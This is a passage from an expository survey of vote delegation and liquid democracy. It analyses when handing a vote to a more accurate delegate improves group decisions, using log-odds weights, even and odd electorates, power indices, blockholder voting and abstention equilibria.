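The gain at 0.55 is the net effect of the two cases in which the transfer changes the result. The other three voters favor the wrong option by one vote with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288 and the right option by one vote with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The transfer corrects a wrong decision with probability 0.7 × 0.45 × 0.288 = 0.0907 and overturns a right one with probability 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.432 = 0.0713, so the gain is 0.0194.

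The sum of the two, 0.162, is the probability that the transfer is pivotal. In those elections the delegate is right 56 per cent of the time (0.0907/0.162) and the delegator 44 per cent. The delegate's advantage is the difference, 0.12, and the gain is the product 0.162 × 0.12 = 0.0194. Here is the same calculation for other delegators:

| Delegator's accuracy | Direct voting | Chance that the transfer is pivotal | Delegate's advantage when it is | Gain |
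|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6840 | 0.166 | +0.217 | +0.0360 |
| 0.55 | 0.7006 | 0.162 | +0.120 | +0.0194 |
| 0.60 | 0.7171 | 0.158 | +0.018 | +0.0029 |
| 0.65 | 0.7337 | 0.155 | −0.088 | −0.0137 |
| 0.70 | 0.7502 | 0.151 | −0.200 | −0.0302 |

The chance that the transfer is pivotal barely changes between rows. Nearly all the difference comes from who tends to be right when it is pivotal. In the last row, the delegate and the delegator are equally likely to be right before the other votes are known. Yet the delegate is wrong in 60 per cent of the elections that the transfer changes, because in all of them the other voters lean against the delegate.

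When the delegator is right with probability 0.55, handing over her vote does as well as any way of combining the five judgements, giving the group a 0.7200 chance of deciding correctly. The ideal rule weights each judgement by the log-odds that it is correct. If the other three voters each have weight 1, the delegate has weight 2.09 and the delegator 0.49. The delegate and any one of the other three then outweigh everyone else, whatever the delegator thinks, but the delegate and delegator together can't outweigh the other three. The delegator's judgement therefore never changes the ideal rule's decision, and the group loses no accuracy when she hands over her vote.

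If the voter is right with probability 0.65, her judgement is worth 1.53 votes. The ideal rule lets her and the delegate together outvote the other three, which majority rule doesn't allow, and it reaches the correct decision with probability 0.740. Equal votes come closer to that (0.734) than transferring her vote does.

Whether delegating improves the decision depends on the other voters as well as on whether the delegate is more accurate. Mooers and colleagues point out how tempting it is to consider accuracy alone. Somebody told that her own information is right 55 per cent of the time and an expert's 70 per cent will compare the two numbers and leave out the other voters. Suppose the delegator's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and the delegate is never less accurate. If she always delegates, her transfers add 0.0029 to decision quality on average. If she delegates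 only when her accuracy is below 0.609, they add 0.0098. Always delegating gets less than a third of the available benefit because the harmful transfers, made when her accuracy is between 0.609 and 0.7, offset most of the gain from the others.

### Even electorates

If the total number of voters is even, the number of remaining voters is also even, so D can be zero. There are then two kinds of close election. Suppose again that the delegator and the delegate disagree.

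If D = 0, direct voting ends in a tie and a coin flip decides. After the transfer, the delegate decides. The chance of a right decision then rises from one half to one if the delegate is right and falls to zero if the delegate is wrong.

If the remaining voters oppose the delegate's alternative by a margin of two votes, it loses under direct voting. After the transfer the vote is tied, and a coin toss gives the alternative an even chance of winning.

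Each of these changes moves the chance of a right decision by one half, so

gain = ½ × {*p*(1 − *q*)[Pr(D = 0) + Pr(D = −2)] − (1 − *p*)*q*[Pr(D = 0) + Pr(D = +2)]}.

How accurate the delegate must be depends on the kind of close election. When the other voters are tied, their votes give no evidence about which option is correct, so the transfer helps on average if the delegate is more accurate than the delegator. When the others lean against the delegate by two votes, the delegate's vote must be stronger evidence than the delegator's vote and two others combined, so the odds of *p* must exceed the odds of *q* times the square of the odds of μ. The overall condition lies between these two.

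If the rest all have accuracy μ and the electorate has *n* voters, then

Pr(D = +2) = Pr(D = 0) × *c* × odds(μ) and Pr(D = −2) = Pr(D = 0) × *c*/odds(μ), where *c* = (*n* − 2)/*n*.

The fraction *c* arises because *n* − 2 people can split evenly in more ways than they can split two votes apart. Putting these into the gain formula shows that it is positive exactly when

odds(*p*) > odds(*q*) × (1 + *c* × odds(μ)) / (1 + *c*/odds(μ)).

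With two voters, no one else votes, so *c* is zero, the last factor is 1, and the delegate only needs to be more accurate than the delegator. Mooers and colleagues make the same point about a decision that involves only a participant and an expert. As the electorate grows, *c* approaches 1 and the last factor approaches odds(μ), so the condition approaches the one for odd electorates. For any even electorate, the factor is smaller than odds(μ) when μ is above one half, so the condition is weaker than for an odd electorate.

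For *p* = 0.7 and μ = 0.6, a delegator in an odd electorate breaks even at 0.609. In an even electorate, the break-even falls from 0.700 with two voters to 0.640 with four, 0.628 with six, 0.619 with ten and 0.610 with a hundred. The difference between odd and even electorates is therefore large only in small groups such as committees.

When the delegator's accuracy is between 0.609 and 0.640, adding a voter can turn a helpful delegation into a harmful one. For example, if the delegator's accuracy is 0.62, a group of four decides correctly with probability 0.691 under direct voting and 0.698 under delegation, a gain of 0.007. Adding a fifth voter with accuracy 0.6, without changing anyone else's accuracy, raises these probabilities to 0.724 and 0.720, so delegation now causes a loss of 0.004.

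In the group of four, the tied elections contribute +0.019 and the elections in which the other two both oppose the delegate contribute −0.012. The transfer helps partly because it makes ties rarer. A coin toss decides 33 per cent of elections under direct voting and 22 per cent after the transfer. A group of five cannot tie, so it does not get this benefit.

This qualifies a remark by Dhillon and colleagues, who assume an odd committee for their single-expert result but note that the results are the same for an even one. Suppose a group of four has one expert of accuracy 0.68 and three members of accuracy 0.6. The expert's judgement is worth 1.86 times as much as another member's, and since that is less than two, their rule would have everybody vote. That is right for a group of three or five, but in this group of four, transferring one member's vote to the expert raises decision quality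 from 0.677 to 0.683.

### Size and sign

The gain is the product of two numbers. The first, the probability that the transfer is pivotal, determines the size of the effect. The second determines its sign, which is positive if the delegate is right more often than the delegator when the transfer is pivotal, and negative if the delegator is.

In odd electorates, the number of voters affects only the size. Here are the results for the delegator of accuracy 0.55, with *p* = 0.7 and μ = 0.6 as before:

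| Voters | Chance that the transfer is pivotal | Delegate's advantage when it is | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.12 | 0.0270 |
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.12 | 0.0194 |
| 11 | 0.094 | 0.12 | 0.0113 |
| 21 | 0.055 | 0.12 | 0.0066 |
| 101 | 0.0048 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 1,001 | 1.6 in 100 billion | 0.12 | 2 in a trillion |

In a group of five the transfer changes the result about once in six elections, and with 101 voters about once in 200. In both groups, 56 of every 100 changes are improvements. Delegating is the right choice in every row of the table, but whether it is worth the trouble depends heavily on the size of the group. For a delegator of accuracy 0.65, the table would look much the same with the signs reversed, and her transfer would lower the chance of a correct decision by 0.014 with five voters and by 0.0004 with 101.

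As the accuracy μ of the other voters rises, close elections become rarer and the delegate's advantage in them shrinks. If the others are only guessing, so that μ is one half, the delegate's advantage over the delegator of accuracy 0.55 is 0.31 instead of 0.12, and the gain is 0.056 with five voters, 0.012 with 101 and 0.004 with 1,001. The gain is largest, and the test easiest to pass, when the other voters know least.

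Choosing a better delegate increases the gain only up to a limit. Among five voters, a delegate of accuracy 0.9 would raise decision quality from 0.771 to 0.864, a gain of 0.093 instead of 0.019. Even a delegate who is never wrong can correct a decision only when the delegator is wrong and the other three voters favor the wrong option by one vote. The probability of this is 0.45 × 0.288 = 0.130, so the delegator cannot raise decision quality by more than that by handing over her vote. With 101 voters, the limit is 0.004.

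### A footnote on single experts

Mooers and colleagues give a condition of the same kind in a footnote to their version of June 2026. In their model everybody knows who the experts are and how accurate they are, but each non-expert's accuracy is her own private information, drawn from a known range. For an odd electorate with one expert, the footnote states that delegation does not improve on direct voting if

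2 × log-odds(lowest accuracy) > log-odds(*p*),

where the lowest accuracy is the bottom of the non-experts' range. This is the odds condition with both the delegator and the rest placed at the bottom of the range. If the expert can't outweigh two of the least accurate voters, the expert can't outweigh any delegator and one more vote, so no transfer helps.

The footnote's inequality rules out a gain when it holds, but a transfer can also fail to help when it doesn't. Even if the delegator has the lowest accuracy in the range, the other voters' accuracies are spread over all of it. She doesn't know those accuracies, so to her each of the others is right with a probability equal to the average. The exact test for the first transfer therefore uses the lowest accuracy for *q* and the average for μ.

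Suppose the expert has accuracy 0.7 and the others' accuracies are spread evenly between some lowest value and 0.7. The footnote rules out a gain once the lowest value exceeds 0.604. By the exact test, even the weakest voter should keep her vote once the lowest value exceeds 0.572. If the lowest value is 0.58, the average is 0.64, and the expert's odds of 2.33 are less than 2.46, the product of the weakest voter's odds (1.38) and the odds at the average accuracy (1.78).

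If voters' accuracy ranges upward from one half, the weakest voters easily meet the condition. A voter whose accuracy is just above one half has odds of about 1 of voting correctly, so the condition reduces to *p* > μ, which holds because the expert is more accurate than the average voter. Mooers and colleagues prove the corresponding step for any number of experts and for both odd and even numbers of voters. Their theorem that allowing delegation can always improve on direct voting in their model depends on this step.

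More experts make the test harder to pass for voters of middling accuracy. With three experts of accuracy 0.7 among fifteen voters, and the other twelve averaging 0.6, the first voter to delegate breaks even at an accuracy of 0.593 instead of 0.609. The remaining voters now include the two experts who did not receive her vote, so a one-vote lead among them is stronger evidence for the delegate's judgment to outweigh. The break-even accuracy is lower still if the delegate already holds other people's votes.

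## When voters already hold unequal numbers of votes

A delegate who already holds other people's votes has to outweigh more opposition before another vote helps. The calculation is the same as for a first transfer, except that the delegate starts with *w* votes instead of one.

### One more vote for the same delegate

Suppose the delegator and everyone in the rest cast one vote each, and the delegator and the delegate disagree. Between the two of them, the delegate's side leads by *w* − 1 votes before the transfer and by *w* + 1 after it. The transfer changes the result only if the rest oppose the delegate by a margin between those two numbers. If the total number of votes is odd, the only such margin is *w*. The gain is therefore

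gain = *p*(1 − *q*) × Pr(D = −*w*) − (1 − *p*)*q* × Pr(D = +*w*).

If the rest all have accuracy μ, a lead of *w* votes for the right alternative is more likely than the same lead for the wrong one, by a factor of odds(μ) for every vote of the lead. The transfer helps exactly when odds(*p*) > odds(*q*) × odds(μ)ʷ, or in logarithms

log-odds(*p*) > log-odds(*q*) + *w* × log-odds(μ).

With *w* = 1, this is the condition for a first transfer. For each vote the delegate already holds, the delegate's own judgement must outweigh one more opposing judgement. When the total number of votes is even, the rest can oppose the delegate by *w* − 1 or *w* + 1 votes but not by *w*. Each of those margins produces a tie before or after the transfer, so each counts half.

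The table gives the accuracy below which a voter should delegate her vote when the total number of votes is odd and the other voters each have accuracy 0.6.

| Votes the delegate already holds | Delegate's accuracy 0.7 | Delegate's accuracy 0.8 | Delegate's accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.727 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.640 | 0.800 |
| 3 | nobody | 0.542 | 0.727 |
| 4 | nobody | nobody | 0.640 |
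| 5 | nobody | nobody | 0.542 |
| 6 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

A delegate of accuracy 0.7 should receive a second extra vote only from somebody who is practically guessing, and a third from nobody.

If two members of the group of five have an accuracy of 0.55 and two stay at 0.6, direct voting has a decision quality of 0.684. Quality rises to 0.709 when one of the weaker members delegates to the member of accuracy 0.7. It falls to 0.700 when the other weaker member does too, because the delegate then holds three of the five votes and decides alone. The second transfer changes the decision only if the other three voters all oppose the delegate. The delegate is right and they are wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.45 × 0.4² = 0.0504, and the delegate is wrong and they are right with probability 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.6² = 0.0594. The loss of 0.009 is the difference between these probabilities.

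The two delegators have the same accuracy and the same delegate, yet one's delegation helps the group and the other's harms it. If they compared only both delegating (0.700) with both voting (0.684), they would choose to delegate and miss that the group does better when only one of them delegates.

The condition implies that voters should be more reluctant to choose a delegate who has already collected many votes. On real platforms, the opposite may happen. Li and Pournaras (2026) argue in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* that when delegations are public as they form, early or well-known delegates attract more votes because they already look popular.

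### Moving several votes at once

Shareholders and token holders often have more than one vote. Suppose a delegator holds *u* votes and gives *v* of them to a delegate who holds *w*. If they disagree, the delegate's lead over the delegator is *w* − *u* before the transfer and *w* − *u* + 2*v* after it. The transfer changes the result if the other voters oppose the delegate by more than *w* − *u* votes and fewer than *w* − *u* + 2*v*, and the end points again produce ties. When *u* is larger than *w*, the lower end point is negative, so the transfer can also matter when the other voters slightly favour the delegate.

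A larger transfer is therefore pivotal more often, but in the additional cases more people oppose the delegate. In one example, a voter with three votes has accuracy 0.6, the delegate has two votes and accuracy 0.7, and ten other people each have one vote and accuracy 0.6.

| Votes handed over | Holder's votes | Delegate's votes | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.782 |
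| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.742 |

Delegating one vote changes the result only when the ten others are tied, and in that case the delegate is more likely to be right than the holder. Delegating all three also lets the delegate overrule leads of two and four votes. When the holder agrees with the side that has such a lead, that side is more likely to be right than the delegate. If a DAO requires a holder to delegate either all her votes or none, this holder should delegate none.

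The formula for the window holds however the rest's votes are distributed, but the factor odds(μ)ʷ assumes that every vote in an opposing lead comes from a different person. Suppose a delegate of accuracy 0.7 already holds three votes, and a voter of accuracy 0.55 is considering adding hers. If the rest are three people of accuracy 0.6 with one vote each, her transfer lowers decision quality from 0.715 to 0.700. If the rest are one person of accuracy 0.6 who holds three votes, it raises quality from 0.673 to 0.700. In both cases the transfer matters when those three votes go against the delegate, but in the second case they reflect only one person's judgement. A delegator therefore has to know how many people hold the opposing votes to judge how strong the opposition is.

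### The best possible weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that when members differ in accuracy, the best weight for each member's vote is the log-odds of that member being correct. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments.

The proof looks at one split of the votes at a time. Suppose the members of a group S vote for one alternative and everyone else votes for the other. Either S is right and the others are wrong, or the reverse. The probability that S is right and the others wrong is the product of the accuracies in S and the error rates outside it. The probability of the reverse is the product of the error rates in S and the accuracies outside it. A decision rule has to declare one side the winner, and it can do no better than to declare the more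 probable one. Dividing one product by the other shows that S is more probably right when

the product of the odds in S > the product of the odds outside S.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule therefore gives each person a weight equal to her log-odds and chooses the side with the greater total weight. No other rule can have a higher decision quality, because this one picks the more probable side in every split.

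Only the ratios between the weights matter. If a voter of accuracy 0.6 counts as 1, a voter of accuracy 0.55 should count as 0.49, one of 0.7 as 2.09, one of 0.8 as 3.42 and one of 0.9 as 5.42. This is also why the table of break-even accuracies stops where it does. A delegate of accuracy 0.9 can usefully receive a vote from a pure guesser when holding five votes but not six, since 5.42 lies between them.

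When a single expert faces members of equal accuracy, delegation should stop once the expert's weight reaches the ideal weight rounded down to a whole number. Dhillon and colleagues prove this for odd committees, except that delegation can stop earlier if the expert already has a majority. The weighted condition with *q* = μ gives the same answer, because adding a vote to an expert with weight *w* helps only if the expert's ideal weight is at least *w* + 1. If the expert's accuracy is 0.7 and the other members' is 0.6, one member should delegate, whether the committee has nine members or 901.

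They also describe a committee of nine in which delegation makes decisions worse. Two members delegate to the expert, and the other six form pairs in which one delegates to the other, so the expert has three votes and three other members have two each. The expert's choice wins unless the other three voters all disagree, which is the best way of combining those four judgements, and no member can improve the decision by changing her choice alone. But the judgements of the five members who delegated are not used, and decision quality is 0.720, compared with 0.757 under direct voting and 0.759 when only one member delegates to the expert.

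Delegation loses no information when the delegator is uninformed. Dhillon and colleagues show that with enough uninformed voters, the informed ones can reach the best decision quality their information allows. In their example, four informed people have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. They convert the log-odds to weights of roughly 3.5, 2.1, 1.5 and 1, round these down to 3, 2, 1 and 1, and conclude that the committee needs three uninformed voters to supply the extra votes. In fact, one is enough. Under the ideal rule, the best judge and any one colleague outvote the other two, and the three colleagues together outvote the best judge. Weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same decisions. If one uninformed person gives her vote to the best judge, decision quality rises from 0.770 to 0.821.

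Usually the available votes only approximate the ideal rule. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, consider five voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Under the ideal rule, the two experts win whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree. This rule has a decision quality of 0.927, compared with 0.877 for direct voting and 0.918 for the best distribution of five whole votes, which the group reaches when one of the weaker voters delegates to an expert. Weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would implement the ideal rule, but they require seven votes and the group has five.

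Zhang and Grossi solve this by letting voters divide their votes. If the weights are scaled to add up to five, the ideal weights are 1.958 for each expert and 0.361 for each weaker voter. Each weaker voter therefore keeps 0.361 of a vote and splits the rest equally between the experts. They prove that dividing votes can produce the ideal weights for any set of accuracies, provided that someone who knows the accuracies works out how much each voter should give to each other voter.

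When votes are already weighted ideally, no voter can improve the decision by delegating. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, prove more generally that a group already using the best rule for independent votes cannot do better by having some members follow others. Following can help a group that is limited to a worse rule, such as one vote each. Likewise, delegation can improve a decision only to the extent that the votes were badly distributed beforehand.

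### What a delegator has to know

Each voter's ideal weight depends only on her own accuracy, but finding the best delegation requires much more information, as Jeff Strnad shows in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*. To be sure of improving the decision, a voter who decides last, after everyone else has delegated, needs to know who will vote, how many votes each of them will cast, and how accurate each of them is. Most voters need all of this information. A small holder may be decisive in only one split of the other votes, and she has to know which side of that split is more likely to be right. The distribution of the other votes matters less to a voter who holds nearly all the votes, since she can largely replace it with a distribution of her own.

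Simple rules of thumb are not a safe substitute. Strnad rejects the rule of delegating to the person whose ideal weight is largest relative to the votes that person already has. In the group of five, after the first delegation, the member of accuracy 0.7 has two votes and log-odds of 0.847, or 0.424 per vote. The members of accuracy 0.6 each have 0.405 per vote. Under this rule, the second voter of accuracy 0.55 would therefore choose the same delegate, which lowers decision quality from 0.709 to 0.700. Choosing a member of accuracy 0.6 would lower it further, to 0.696, so she should keep her vote.

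In practice, voters delegate at about the same time rather than after seeing everyone else's choices, so a voter who plans to give one expert a single extra vote may find that ten others had the same plan. With several rounds of delegation, voters can see the effect of the previous round, but if the number of rounds is fixed, the same problem returns in the last one.

Someone who knew every voter's accuracy could collect all the votes and redistribute them in the ideal proportions. The other voters would have to recognise this person, which is a different skill from judging the question or one another's accuracy. Members of a small group who know each other well may know each other's accuracy, but then they may not need to delegate. If everyone knows all the accuracies and has heard all the opinions, each member can work out which alternative is more likely to be right, and all will vote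 for it.

### Weight and power

Four voters who hold 3, 2, 2 and 2 votes always reach the same majority decision as they would with 2, 1, 1 and 1. Vote counts matter only because they determine which groups of voters can win together, so a person's share of the votes can be a poor guide to her influence.

Lionel Penrose (1946) and John Banzhaf (1965) introduced the usual measures of a voter's influence. The Banzhaf index is a voter's chance of deciding the result when everyone else votes by coin flip. Penrose measured how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, which equals half the Banzhaf index. The table gives both measures for groups of three.

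| Votes | Shares of the votes | Who wins | Banzhaf index | Penrose's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 40%, 40%, 20% | Any two | ½, ½, ½ | ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | The first voter | 1, 0, 0 | ½, 0, 0 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 71%, 14%, 14% | The first voter | 1, 0, 0 | ½, 0, 0 |

With votes of 2, 2 and 1, the person with one vote has as much power as the others. If one vote passes from the second person to the first, the distribution becomes 3, 1, 1, and the first person decides everything. Giving that person two more votes changes nothing. Nitzan and Paroush note in their 1984 article that these are the only two kinds of rule worth considering for three voters, majority and the judgement of a single person. If the first voter has accuracy 0.7 and the others 0.6, the first voter deciding alone has a decision quality of 0.700, and the majority has 0.696.

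In the group of five, everyone starts with a Banzhaf index of 0.375. After one delegation, the delegate has twice as many votes as each remaining voter but three times the power, 0.75 against 0.25. After a second delegation, the delegate's index is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

Both measures assume coin-flip votes. The effect on decision quality depends on the same probability of deciding the result, but calculated from the voters' actual accuracies. Raising a voter's accuracy by one percentage point raises decision quality by that probability times one percentage point, as with T when votes are equal. If no split of the other votes makes her ballot decisive, her accuracy has no effect. Strnad gives the example of three people with three votes each and a crowd of small holders who have one vote between them. Any two large holders have a majority, so even a small holder who was never wrong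 would not improve the decision.

A delegator doesn't necessarily lose her own influence either, since she can withdraw her vote. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, extend the Banzhaf index to measure this influence. Their index is the probability that a person turns a random coalition of voters from losing to winning by joining it. A delegated vote counts only if the coalition contains the delegator, the final delegate and everyone through whom the vote passed. In their example, four people need three votes to win. If three of them delegate directly to the fourth, the fourth has an index of ½ and each delegator ¼. If instead the first delegates to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth, the fourth still casts four votes but has an index of only ¼, because three of those votes depend on the third person. The first person's index falls to zero,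 because the other three can win without her, and if any of them is missing, her vote doesn't count.

### Dictators among equally accurate voters

In this literature, a dictator is a voter with more votes than all the others combined. Whether having one is bad depends on the dictator's accuracy. In the group with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the most accurate voter does better alone than the majority does. Shahkar (2022) proves in *Vote Delegation in a Voting with Weighted Majority Rule* that if all voters are equally accurate and their accuracy is above one half, every distribution of votes without a dictator leads to better decisions than one with a dictator. With a dictator, decision quality equals the accuracy of one person.

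Unlike the delegators discussed so far, those in Shahkar's model would otherwise not vote, so the group loses no judgement when they delegate. They also choose a delegate at random. If there is already a dictator, delegation can therefore never lower decision quality, and it raises quality whenever it ends the dictatorship. For example, suppose three voters hold 1, 1 and 5 votes, and a delegator with four votes gives them to one of the three at random. Two times out of three, the votes go to a small voter and the distribution becomes 1, 5, 5, which is equivalent to majority rule among the three. If everyone has accuracy 0.6, average decision quality rises from 0.600 to 0.632.

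Shahkar also asks how much a single delegation can achieve. The largest gain she finds comes from a dictator surrounded by many small voters, when one of the small voters receives almost as many votes as the dictator holds. If the two large voters agree, they win. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the small voters decides. The gain is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (2M − 1),

where *p* is everyone's accuracy and M the decision quality of the remaining small voters under direct voting. With 1,001 of them and an accuracy of 0.55, quality rises from 0.550 to 0.797. The gain can approach 0.25 but not reach it. Shahkar proves that no other distribution does better for groups of up to nine voters and conjectures the same for larger ones.

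Between these extremes, she looked for a simple indicator of when delegation helps. She drew 1,000 random distributions of votes among ten equally accurate voters and compared decision quality with three measures of inequality. Quality correlated strongly with all three, at −0.97 for the variance of the weights, −0.97 for the Gini coefficient and −0.84 for the largest voter's Shapley–Shubik index, another measure of power. But quality didn't fall steadily as any of these measures rose, so a more equal distribution doesn't guarantee a better decision. Measures based on the weights alone are limited in this way because many distributions produce the same decision rule, while a tiny change in the weights can produce a different one.

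### When a large shareholder should leave votes uncast

Shareholders in a company usually hold unequal numbers of votes. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's 2017 working paper cites a survey in which 96 per cent of a representative sample of American public firms had at least one blockholder, usually defined as a shareholder with 5 per cent or more of the shares. The largest blockholder held 26 per cent on average.

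*Blockholder voting* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2020) shows that a blockholder who wants the company to decide correctly may do best by voting only some of her shares. Suppose she has ten votes and accuracy 0.7, and eleven other shareholders have one vote each and accuracy 0.6. If she casts all ten, she loses only when all eleven oppose her, and decision quality is 0.701. Her ideal weight is 2.09 votes, so she does better by casting two, which raises quality to 0.790. If she casts none, it is 0.753.

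The working paper *Blockholder Voting* (2017) models a blockholder who can cast only an even number of votes, while the other shareholders have an odd number between them. She casts her ideal weight rounded down to an even number, or all her votes if she has fewer. Rounding down sometimes gives too few votes. At accuracy 0.8 her ideal weight is 3.42, which rounds down to two votes and gives a decision quality of 0.827 in this company, while casting four votes gives 0.836. Rounding to the nearest even number works better because she should overrule any opposing lead smaller than her ideal weight. Here that includes a lead of three, which takes four votes to overrule.

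A blockholder may also have too few votes for how well informed she is. If she can announce her vote beforehand, some of the other shareholders do best to ignore their own judgement and copy her vote, which has the same effect on the count as delegating to her. If she has accuracy 0.9, two votes and the same eleven fellow shareholders, and everyone follows their own judgement, decision quality is 0.864, lower than the 0.9 she would achieve by deciding alone. If three of the eleven copy her vote, it rises to 0.903. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro take this as an argument for tolerating some coordination among activist investors, though they leave out the profits that such groups may make at other shareholders' expense.

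They also examine a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that since 2003 has required investment advisers, such as mutual funds, to vote in their clients' best interest. Many advisers read this as a duty to vote all their shares. In the model, doing so harms decisions when the adviser holds many more votes than her ideal weight. Requiring her to vote all her shares may have an offsetting benefit if information is costly. A blockholder with ten of 21 shares pays the whole cost of becoming informed but receives less than half of the resulting gain, so she may not do so. If she has to cast all ten votes, an uninformed vote does more damage to her own investment, which gives her a stronger reason to become informed.

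That benefit disappears if she can sell the shares instead. She could also sell shares she doesn't intend to vote, but buyers can't see whether she has informed herself. If they take the sale as a sign that she hasn't and offer less, she may prefer to keep the shares without voting them.

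## Abstaining compared with delegating

A blockholder can leave some of her votes uncast, while a voter with a single vote can cast it, withhold it or give it to somebody else. Abstaining and delegating both remove her own judgement from the count, but delegating leaves the total number of votes unchanged, while abstaining lowers it by one. Abstaining therefore makes a tie possible if the total was odd and impossible if it was even.

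### One voter's three options

Suppose one voter of accuracy *q* is deciding what to do, and the other N − 1 voters all vote. If N is odd, voting raises the chance of a correct decision by T × (*q* − ½) compared with abstaining, as shown earlier, where T is the chance that the others tie. A voter with *q* above ½ should therefore vote rather than abstain, however much more accurate the others are.

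If N is even, her vote matters only when it turns a one-vote lead among the others into a tie. She helps if N/2 − 1 of the others are right and so is she. She does harm if N/2 of them are right and she is wrong. Either way the chance of a right decision moves by one half, so voting beats abstaining by

½ × {*q* × Pr(N/2 − 1 of the others are right) − (1 − *q*) × Pr(N/2 of the others are right)}.

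If the others all have accuracy μ, the second probability is odds(μ) times the first, and the expression is positive only if *q* is above μ. This is the rule for adding one member to an odd group, applied to that member's choice between voting and abstaining. For example, a voter of accuracy 0.65 should abstain if everybody else has accuracy 0.7. If the others differ in accuracy, *q* has to exceed the probability that their majority is right when it leads by one vote.

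In the next table, one of the other voters has accuracy 0.7 and would be the delegate, and the rest have accuracy 0.6. The last three columns give decision quality.

| Voters | The voter's accuracy | She votes | She abstains | She delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.6665 | 0.6960 | 0.6980 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.7015 | 0.6960 | 0.6980 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.7006 | 0.6840 | 0.7200 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.7337 | 0.6840 | 0.7200 |

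In the group of four, the weaker voter does almost as well by abstaining as by delegating. In the group of five, abstaining is the worst choice for both voters.

Whether delegating beats abstaining does not depend on the voter's own accuracy, since neither choice uses her judgement. In an odd electorate, the two choices can give different results only when the other voters tie. A coin toss then decides if she abstains, and the delegate decides if she delegates. In a tie, the odds that the delegate is right are odds(*p*)/odds(μ), where *p* is the delegate's accuracy and μ is that of the rest. Delegating is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than μ.

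When the number of voters is even, abstaining and delegating lead to different results only if the delegate's side is one vote behind without the voter's ballot. If the voter abstains, that side loses, and if she delegates, the delegate's second vote produces a tie. In this case the other voters favor the opposite side by two votes, so delegating is better only if odds(*p*) is greater than odds(μ)², where *p* is the delegate's accuracy and μ is the other voters' accuracy. A delegate of accuracy 0.7 among voters of accuracy 0.6 barely meets this condition, with 2.33 against 2.25, and a delegate of accuracy 0.68 does not. In the group of four with an expert of accuracy 0.68, transferring one member's vote to the expert raises decision quality from 0.677 to 0.683, but it rises to 0.686 if that member abstains.

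### When it is stable for everyone to vote

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no voter can do better by changing only her own. Mooers and colleagues ask whether it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote when each non-expert knows only her own accuracy, which can lie anywhere from one half up to the experts' accuracy. Two lemmas in their appendix show that the answer differs between the two rules.

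Their Lemma A.3 shows that, when voters may abstain, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote if and only if N is odd. If N is odd and all the others vote, a voter gains T × (*q* − ½) by voting instead of abstaining, which is never negative for a voter who is right at least half the time. If N is even, a voter whose accuracy is close to one half prefers to abstain.

Their proof of the even case is incomplete. They write that the choice matters only when exactly N/2 of the others are right, but it also matters when N/2 − 1 are right. Without that second term, voting comes out worse than abstaining for every accuracy below 1. Even a voter who is right 99 per cent of the time would do better to abstain, which contradicts their own result that experts always vote.

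The lemma still holds after the correction. For a voter who is guessing, the full expression equals one quarter of Pr(N/2 − 1 right) − Pr(N/2 right). The other voters are all at least as accurate as a coin flip, and nearly all are more accurate, so a one-vote lead among them is more often right than wrong, and the difference is negative. In the group of four, the guessing voter lowers decision quality by 0.047 if she votes, whereas the formula with one event would give a loss of 0.111.

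With delegation, everybody voting is never an equilibrium, whether N is odd or even (Lemma A.2). With one expert, this follows from the odds condition, which a voter who is almost guessing always meets. With several experts, a delegated vote goes to one of them at random, so the proof has to show that on average more than half of the experts are right in a tie, which is better than the voter's own guess. It pairs each tie in which a minority of the experts are right with the mirror-image tie in which that many are wrong. The second is always more likely, because experts are more accurate than the other voters.

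The lemmas matter because Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that when all voters want the same outcome, the best combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Otherwise, a voter could produce a better combination by changing only her own strategy. So if everybody voting is not an equilibrium, some equilibrium in which people delegate or abstain does strictly better. Delegation therefore always offers a possible improvement in this model. For abstention, the argument works only if N is even.

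When N is odd, abstention may or may not offer an equilibrium that is better than everyone voting. Mooers and colleagues prove this with one expert and two non-experts. If the expert has accuracy 0.7 and the non-experts' accuracies range from 0.5 to 0.7, mostly near the top, with an average of 0.65, there are only two equilibria. Either all three vote, and decision quality is 0.741, or both non-experts abstain and the expert decides alone, with quality 0.700. The worse equilibrium is stable because, if one non-expert abstains, only two voters remain. The other non-expert can then change the result only by tying with the better-informed expert, so she abstains too.

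The same mechanism can also prevent two abstentions that would together help the group. In the group of five with accuracies 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.55, direct voting gives a quality of 0.684. If one of the two weakest members abstains, quality falls to 0.667, so neither has a reason to abstain alone. If both abstain, it rises to 0.696. Delegating does not require two members to coordinate, since one weak member can raise quality to 0.709 by giving her vote to the best judge.

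### The swing voter's curse

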